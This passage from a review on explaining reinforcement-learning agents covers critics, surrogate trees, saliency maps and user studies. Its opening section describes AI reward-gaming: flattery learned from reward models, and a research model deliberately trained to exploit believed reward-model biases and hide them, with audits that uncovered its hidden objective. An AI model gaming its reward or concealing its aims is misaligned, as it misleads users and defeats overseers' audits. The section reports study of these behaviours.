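Critics have mostly challenged how widely the argument applies. *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted in response, reports that the writer gwern considers reward the target of a broad range of algorithms. AlphaZero is a clear example, because it searches for moves that lead to a win, which is what its reward measures. In a note added in 2023, Turner limited the essay to methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, which train a policy without a model of the environment. Most training of language models on reward models uses methods of this kind.

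Part of the dispute is about what "target" means. Training pushes a policy toward higher scores, and the formula for the best policy describes where that push would end. The formula holds whether the policy reasons about scores or has only acquired habits that score well. A model can therefore flatter users because the reward model gave flattery higher scores during training, even if it isn't flattering them in order to get a high score.

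Language models also differ from Turner's robot because they are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. If a model sometimes reasons about what would score well, training could strengthen that reasoning. Turner wrote in the 2022 essay that he had not analyzed this case. He has since come to think reward-seeking is more likely, though he still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously from ordinary training.

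### A model trained to please reward models

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built a model that acts on its beliefs about reward models, to test whether other researchers could discover its hidden objective. *Diff Mining* (2026) recounts that the model learned 52 false claims about what reward models favor. One was that they score recipes higher for including chocolate, even where it makes no sense. Further training taught the model to hide these biases. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes an open copy of the model that learned the claims from artificial documents and practiced exploiting them in demonstrations.

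The model also acted on biases it had only read about and had not been trained to exploit. Separate habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, would not produce this behavior. The model behaved as if it had learned a general rule to do whatever it believed reward models favor.

This comes close to Turner's reward optimizer, because the model makes its answers worse to suit an imagined scorer. The researchers trained the behavior on purpose, so it doesn't refute his argument, but it does show that a language model can turn beliefs about reward into new behavior.

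The behavior came from false claims about reward models that the policy had learned in training, so examining a real reward model would not have predicted the chocolate. Only the policy or its training data could reveal those claims. *Diff Mining* compares a model's outputs before and after fine-tuning, token by token, which amounts to reading its implicit reward. The tokens that stood out included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language named in another claim) and "AI", which pointed to the theme the claims share.

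*Introspection Adapters* instead trained a small add-on that makes a model describe its own learned behaviors. Across 100 general questions, the copied model described 16 of the 52 behaviors, including one it had picked up without direct training, but it never said it was trying to score well with reward models.

A more direct test would be to tell the model that reward models have stopped favoring chocolate. If it then stopped adding chocolate to its recipes, its belief about the scores would be part of what causes the behavior. If it kept adding chocolate, the behavior would be a habit, and the belief would explain only how the model acquired it.

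## Value-based explanations compared with surrogate explainers

A critic does not explain a policy well when the policy chooses actions the critic rates poorly, and some agents have no critic. In either case, researchers can fit a surrogate explainer to the trained agent. We can compare the two approaches fairly by using both to predict what the agent will do next, what it would do if something changed, and how much reward will follow.

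In the small world with three states, the greedy agent always goes down. A decision tree fitted to its actions needs only one rule, "go down", to match the agent every time. The Q-values predict the same actions and also put the return from state 2 at 0.9, whereas someone with only the tree would have to run it in the world and add up the rewards. If we overwrite the value of going up from state 2 with 0.95, the agent goes up from there, as the edited Q-values predict, while the tree still predicts "go down".

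The tree does better for the agent that flips a coin. A tree that outputs probabilities would assign 50% to each direction, while the critic's values would wrongly suggest that the agent always goes down.

| Question | Q-function of a greedy agent | Critic of a separate policy | Tree fitted to the actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will the agent do next? | The action with the highest Q | Reliable only where the policy agrees with it | Right as often as the tree matches the agent |
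| What if the observation changes? | The action with the highest Q for the new observation | Shows how the predicted return changes | Right if the tree uses the same information as the agent |
| How much reward will follow? | As accurate as the critic | As accurate as the critic | No answer without running the tree |

A greedy agent's Q-function has an unfair advantage over a surrogate in predicting the agent's actions, because running it on a new observation is the same as running the agent. But it is also as hard to read as the agent. A small surrogate tree gives people a rule they can apply themselves, though the agent may follow a different one.

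### Fitting a tree to a policy

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the state, such as whether the ball is to the left of the paddle, that ends in an action. The simplest way to fit one is to record what the agent does and train the tree to copy it. But once the tree makes a mistake, it can reach states the agent never visited, where it has no examples to copy. The DAGGER algorithm solves this by using the tree to play, looking up what the agent would have done in each state the tree reached, and refitting the tree with these examples included.

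DAGGER treats all mistakes as equally bad. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, use the agent's values to focus on the costly ones. Their method, VIPER, gives each state the weight

V(s) − min Q(s, a),

which is the most that one wrong action there could cost, and picks training examples in proportion to these weights. In the small world, the weights are 0.81 for state 1, 0.171 for state 2 and 0.19 for state 3. If the data contained each state equally often, VIPER would use state 1 more than four times as often as either of the others, because going up from there ends the episode with no reward.

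This makes the trees much smaller. VIPER needed 769 nodes to get a perfect score in Atari Pong, while DAGGER needed 7,967. In Cart Pole, 3 nodes were enough. A running robot trained with PPO was harder to copy. Its tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the original policy.

Even the smaller trees can be hard to understand. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people can look up the rules that led to an action in a deep tree but can't work through the tree unaided. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees perform worse than trees of their size could. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that the extracted tree performs poorly when a tree can't approximate the original policy well.

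VIPER's weights are designed to make the tree play well rather than match the agent, and Bastani and colleagues prove that these aims can conflict. In a version of their example, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with ten squares on each side. The original policy goes left and, one square before the end, steps down to a large prize. A slightly smaller prize sits at the right end. A policy that always goes left matches the original in 10 of the 11 states it visits, but it misses the step down and gets no reward. A policy that always goes right matches in only 1 of 11 and gets nearly the full reward. VIPER's measure ranks the second policy higher, although it describes the original's behavior very poorly.

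If the original agent has no Q-function, VIPER uses the logarithm of the policy's action probabilities instead. A state then gets a large weight when the policy almost never takes one of the actions, even if the choice of action there barely affects the reward.

Bastani and colleagues also found a flaw in a tree that the original network didn't share. For a simplified version of Pong, VIPER produced a 31-node tree that played perfectly in tests. The researchers then used a program to check the tree for every starting position in a specified range. It found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can move back and forth and miss it. The original network handled this case correctly, so anyone who used the tree to explain the network would have blamed it for a fault it didn't have. (The network may have had other faults that nobody found.)

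The flaw mattered to Bastani and colleagues for a different reason. They wanted to use the tree in place of the network, so they corrected the flaw by adding one node and then used the program to prove that the tree never loses. Once a tree replaces the agent, the tree's rules faithfully explain the behavior.

A surrogate can also use different information from the agent. In Atari Pong, the original network saw images, while the tree received measurements such as the ball's position and speed. A change to the background could affect the network but not the tree. Because a surrogate learns only from the states in its training data, Milani and colleagues caution that it may not generalize to new situations.

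### Trees that copy the values

A tree can also copy an agent's Q-values instead of its actions. *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees* (Liu, Schulte and colleagues, 2018) fits a separate tree for each action of a DQN agent. Each tree divides the states into regions and estimates Q in each region as a weighted sum of the state's features. The method adjusts the weights to match the trained agent's Q-values as the agent plays. When this no longer improves the fit enough in a region, the method splits the region so that the Q-values within each part vary as little as possible.

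A tree like this gives a value for every action, so it can be used to answer all the questions in the table above. (Saulières notes that other linear model trees approximate the policy directly.) But a closer match to the Q-values doesn't guarantee better play. The table shows results for trees fitted to data from the DQN agents' training. The error is the average absolute difference between the tree's values and the DQN's.

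| Model | Mountain Car: error | Mountain Car: reward | Cart Pole: error | Cart Pole: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original DQN | 0 | −126 | 0 | 176 |
| Linear model U-tree | 0.47 | −155 | 13.8 | 146 |
| CART | 0.28 | −157 | 16.0 | 101 |
| M5, constant values | 0.27 | −200 | 25.7 | 66 |
| M5, linear models | 0.18 | −179 | 19.1 | 50 |

In Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, the tree with the smallest error got less reward than the U-tree, whose error was more than twice as large. Liu and colleagues think this is because much of the data came from early in training, when the DQN often acted badly. The other trees gave all of it equal weight, while the U-tree gave more weight to recent examples. The other trees then tended to choose badly at critical moments, such as when the pole in Cart Pole was tipping over fast. As with critics, average error is also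 a poor guide to whether a tree ranks the actions correctly.

Liu and colleagues didn't report how often the trees chose the same action as the DQN, so neither measure shows how well the trees predict the DQN's next action. They also used the trees to rank features by influence. Velocity came first in Mountain Car and the pole's angle in Cart Pole, which is plausible because it fits the common understanding of these tasks. To test whether the ranking is true of the DQN, they would have to change those inputs and see whether the DQN's actions change more than when they change other inputs.

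### What saliency maps can show

A saliency map is a heat map showing which parts of an image most affect a network's output. To make one, researchers often blur a small patch, record how much the output changes, and repeat this over the whole image. They can also hide one object at a time and record the change in Q. Saliency maps can therefore describe a policy or a critic, depending on which output researchers measure.

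*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined how researchers use saliency maps. Of 90 papers reviewed, 11 used the maps as evidence about an agent's behavior, making 46 claims in total. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned. Only three claims came with further evidence, which in one case was more saliency maps. Some claims were hard to test, such as one that an agent had mistaken a diver for an enemy.

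Atrey and colleagues recommend turning each claim into a prediction and testing it by changing the game. They used versions of Atari games that let them move individual objects, so the changed images were still valid game screens. Blurring a patch of the screen, by contrast, creates an image the game could never produce, and the network's output for it may be meaningless.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Agents often dig a tunnel through the bricks and send the ball behind the wall, which has led to the well-known claim that they aim at tunnels. A saliency map seemed to confirm this by highlighting the area around the tunnel. But when Atrey and colleagues mirrored the bricks, the highlighting didn't follow the tunnel to its new position, whether or not they also mirrored the ball and paddle.

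This shows that the agent hasn't learned to aim at tunnels wherever they are, or at least that the map isn't evidence that it has. The agent could still aim at tunnels on the side where it usually digs. Measuring where it sends the ball in both versions would test whether it does more directly than comparing maps.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for coming up with explanations but not for confirming them. The CoinRun researchers used their value attributions to come up with explanations, then tested the buzzsaw feature by removing it from the network.

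### Using the critic to divide up a policy

Some surrogates use the critic to decide where they need more detail. Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026), in *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, replace a policy with a set of linear functions, each of which applies in one region of the state space. They tested this on agents trained with TD3, whose actions are continuous quantities such as forces. The method has four steps:

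1. Record the agent's states and actions over 100 episodes and fit one linear function to them.
2. In each region, find the states that are far from the center. Use the critic to evaluate the action that the linear function would take in each of these states, and keep those with the lowest values.
3. Group the remaining states into clusters and make the center of each cluster the center of a new region.
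4. Assign every state to the nearest center, refit the functions and repeat.

The table compares this method with a version that places new regions at random. The results are averages over 20 runs.

| Task | Original reward | Reward, critic-guided | Reward, random | Regions, critic-guided | Regions, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple navigation | 15.2 | 13.5 | 13.4 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| Mountain Car | 93.7 | 90.8 | 91.9 | 5.8 | 14.4 |
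| Lunar Lander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 160.8 | 55.9 | 152.0 |
| Two-legged walking | 313.0 | 226.0 | 195.1 | 116.7 | 363.8 |

The surrogates that used the critic needed roughly a third to a half as many regions as those that didn't, and earned about the same reward on the first three tasks. Neither version came close to the original on the walking task.

The method may still put regions in the wrong places, because it targets low values rather than serious mistakes. A value can be low because the surrogate's action is bad or because every action in that state is bad. In the small world, a surrogate that correctly goes down everywhere has a value of 0.81 in state 1 and 1 in state 3. The method would favor adding a region near state 1, where there is nothing to correct. Subtracting the surrogate's value from the value of the agent's own action would avoid this problem.

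The resulting rules can be easy to read. In one run on Mountain Car, the method found only three regions. In the middle one, the force on the car was

−1.85x + 39.9v − 1.57,

where x is the car's position and v its velocity. At x = −0.573, a car at rest gets a force of −0.51, which pushes it left, up the slope behind it. If the car passes the same point moving right at 0.02, the force is 0.29, which speeds it up toward the goal. The rule therefore shows how the surrogate builds momentum.

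Deproost and colleagues evaluated the surrogates by the reward they earned. They didn't measure how closely the surrogates' actions matched the original agent's, or whether both responded the same way to a change. The finished rules contain no values, so a reader can't use them to find out how much reward the original agent expected.

### Fitting a return predictor to a finished policy

*CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2024) instead fits a new value function to a finished policy. The paper studies two controllers for computer networks. One picks the video quality for each few seconds of a stream, and the other sets how fast a computer sends data. Both controllers' rewards are already sums of meaningful parts. For video, these are picture quality, changes in quality, and stalling (when playback stops to wait for data).

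To get training data, the researchers replay recorded network conditions, let the controller act, and add up the discounted rewards that follow, separately for each type. A network then learns to predict these totals from the state and the action. Some runs begin with an exploratory action so that the network also learns about actions the controller would not take. The targets are observed returns, so the predictor avoids the errors of bootstrapping, but they are noisy and the predictor needs many of them.

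Patel and colleagues compare the return predictor with LIME, a widely used method that fits a simple linear model around one input to find the most influential features. In their example, the controller chose medium quality at one moment and high quality at another, although recent conditions were similar. LIME listed the same main features for both choices at both moments: recent transmission times, video chunk sizes and the amount of buffered video. The return predictor showed that high quality would probably cause stalling at the first moment but not at the second.

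The example shows that the return predictor can distinguish choices that LIME's lists don't. But it is only one example, and the paper gives no scores for LIME. LIME may also have been right about which features mattered, which is a different question. Patel and colleagues expect other feature-based methods to have the same problem but didn't test them.

The researchers compared the predictor with two methods that estimate returns by sampling future network conditions. The predictor had smaller errors for every type of reward with both controllers, including for actions the controllers didn't take. It took less than 10 milliseconds per prediction, compared with 50 to 250 for sampling. When the researchers used the predictions to warn of serious problems in video streams, the predictor detected long stalls reliably with few false alarms. The sampling methods missed all the long stalls. They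 caught more of the large drops in quality than the predictor did, but with more false alarms.

Patel and colleagues call these explanations "high-fidelity", but here fidelity means accuracy in predicting returns, not agreement with the controller's actions. The predictor has no effect on those actions. It can show that medium quality was the better choice because of stalling, but not that the controller chose it for that reason. One way to test this would be to change the conditions that make stalling likely and see whether the controller changes its choice.

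In another experiment, the researchers looked at cases in which the video controller lowered the quality even though conditions seemed good. With a weight of 100 on the stalling penalty, the predictor usually identified stalling as the main reason. With weights of 25 and 10, the controller lowered the quality less often when conditions seemed good, and stalling was less often the main reason. This suggests that the penalty shaped the policy during training.

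In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) add a small random shift to each of a policy's actions, record the total reward, and use the results to fit a model with one cause and one effect. The cause summarizes the states and actions, and the effect is the total reward. The fitting favors models that respond to the shifts in the same way as the full system. They applied the method to controlling a pendulum and to a robot that plays table tennis. The method is better suited to explaining why a policy succeeds or fails than why it chose a particular action, because each shift comes after the policy has made its choice.

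### Why there is no overall winner

None of these papers compares an agent's own critic with a surrogate for the same agent on how well each predicts actions, the effects of changes and outcomes. Bastani and colleagues compare trees with other trees, as do Liu and colleagues. Deproost and colleagues compare two versions of their own method, and Patel and colleagues score their predictor only against sampling. The results therefore don't show which kind of explanation is generally more faithful.

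Even a direct comparison might not settle the question, because different measures of faithfulness can favor different explanations. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this for three common measures:

- Sufficiency measures how much the output falls when we keep only the features that the explanation names. A smaller fall is better.
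- Comprehensiveness measures how much the output falls when we remove those features. A larger fall is better.
- Infidelity applies to explanations that give each feature a number. It measures how badly those numbers predict the change in the output when the input changes.

Any two of these measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. For example, suppose a car's camera and radar both detect an obstacle on a wet road, and the car brakes with a probability of 0.9. Without any of this information, the probability would be 0.2. Detection by one sensor or both adds 0.5, and the wet road adds 0.2. One explanation of the braking names the camera, and the other names the wet road.

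| Explanation | Probability of braking with only this feature | Probability of braking without this feature |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Wet road | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The camera scores higher on sufficiency because the car would probably brake with the camera alone. The wet road scores higher on comprehensiveness because removing the camera makes no difference while the radar still works. Both measurements are correct. "The car braked because of the camera" can mean that the camera was enough or that it was necessary, and only the first is true.

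Shanklin and colleagues argue that most disagreements between measures are of this kind. The general idea of faithfulness doesn't specify what an explanation claims, so the people who use the explanation have to decide. Shanklin and colleagues reconstruct eight measures in terms of which inputs each one compares, what counts as a good result and how it combines the results. Their case study is the notices that American lenders must send to people they refuse credit, where the law and the purpose of the notice help settle some of these choices.

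Their analysis covers explanations that score or select a prediction model's input features, so it doesn't apply directly to critics or trees. Evaluating an explanation of an agent also requires choosing whether to measure the action, the predicted value or the actual return. The same explanation can be rated differently depending on that choice, as in the road sign example.

Whether value-based explanations are more faithful than surrogates therefore depends on the agent and the question. For a greedy agent with reward components, the question "Would this agent have gone the other way if it had expected a smaller penalty?" has a clear answer. For a PPO agent, lowering the penalty the critic predicts would not change the action, so a surrogate that closely matches the policy would be a better guide to what the agent does.

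### What people learn from explanations

User studies test whether an explanation helps people, which is easier to measure. Anderson and colleagues used their strategy game to test 124 people with no training in AI. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which of four objects the agent would attack, then saw what it did. One group saw nothing more, while the others also saw bars showing the component Q-values, saliency maps, or both. At the end, all participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

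People who saw both explanations described the agent significantly better than people who saw neither. When the explanations were analyzed separately, the benefit of the bars was statistically significant (p = 0.012), while that of the saliency maps was only marginally significant (p = 0.086). The explanations also helped people notice different things. Of the 46 people who mentioned that the agent was maximizing its score, 36 had seen the bars. Of the 15 who noticed that it behaved differently when it was close to dying, 10 had seen the saliency maps.

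However, the better descriptions didn't lead to consistently better predictions. Accuracy varied widely between decisions, and no group improved over time. At some decisions, every group did no better than guessing. At three others, people with both explanations were the least accurate and people with none the most. Some participants said there was too much information to take in. The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

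The saliency maps in this study showed which objects affected each component value, so Anderson and colleagues were comparing two ways of interpreting the same critic rather than comparing a critic with a surrogate.

A critic can also help by choosing which moments to show people. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, make short video summaries of an agent's behavior. They define the importance of a state as

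max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a),

the gap between the best and the worst action. For a greedy agent, this is the same as VIPER's weight, because V is then the highest Q. In the small world, HIGHLIGHTS would therefore start with state 1.

HIGHLIGHTS runs the agent and keeps the most important moments, along with the steps just before and after each one. When it finds a more important moment, it replaces the least important one in the summary. Another version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new moment with the most similar one in the summary, so that the clips don't all show the same situation. Amir and Amir tested the summaries with agents that played Ms. Pac-Man, using five clips per agent. People who had to choose an agent to play on their behalf were more likely to pick the better one after watching HIGHLIGHTS summaries than after watching random clips or the start of a game, and HIGHLIGHTS-DIV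 summaries helped further.

The importance formula relies on the value of the worst action, which the agent rarely takes and the critic may estimate badly. Amir and Amir also note that the formula is sensitive to the number of possible actions. But an error in the critic does less harm here than in a chart of values, because even if the program might pick an unimportant moment, the clip would still show what the agent did.

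Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) tested HIGHLIGHTS and reward bars together in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*. After excluding careless answers, they had 127 online participants for a driving task called Highway and 159 for Pacman. The agents in each task had different priorities. For instance, one Highway agent got 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for driving in the right-hand lane. For each pair of reward types, participants had to say which one the agent prioritized or whether it had no preference.

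Half of the groups saw moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, and the other half saw moments chosen at random. Within each half, one group saw short videos and the other saw still images with reward bars. The bars significantly improved people's answers in both tasks. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pacman, and only without the bars. Adding HIGHLIGHTS to the bars made no significant difference overall, but it seemed to help when an agent's priorities were close together. The table shows the share of correct answers for two such agents.

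| What people saw | Highway agent that prefers speed | Pacman agent that prefers eating ghosts |
|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 18% | 12% |
| HIGHLIGHTS | 26% | 30% |
| Random moments with bars | 44% | 20% |
| HIGHLIGHTS with bars | 55% | 31% |

Guessing among three answers would be right 33% of the time, so no group did better than chance on the Pacman agent. The bars led to better answers than the videos did, but they didn't make people more confident or satisfied.

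Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task was well suited to the bars, since it asked about the reward types the bars displayed. In Pacman, they also used the agents' Q-values to help decide which answers were correct. In Towers and colleagues' study, where people did better with videos, the summary of predicted rewards showed when rewards would come but not their type.

Neither Anderson and colleagues nor Septon and colleagues included a surrogate such as a decision tree, so their results don't show whether people learn more from values or from rules. The results also don't show that the bars were faithful. Septon and colleagues trained their agents with HRA, whose components determine the agent's choices but can be wrong about the rewards it will get. People could still use the bars to work out the agent's priorities. In Highway, a note listing the points for each type of reward would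 have helped them even more, without revealing anything about how the agent chooses its actions.
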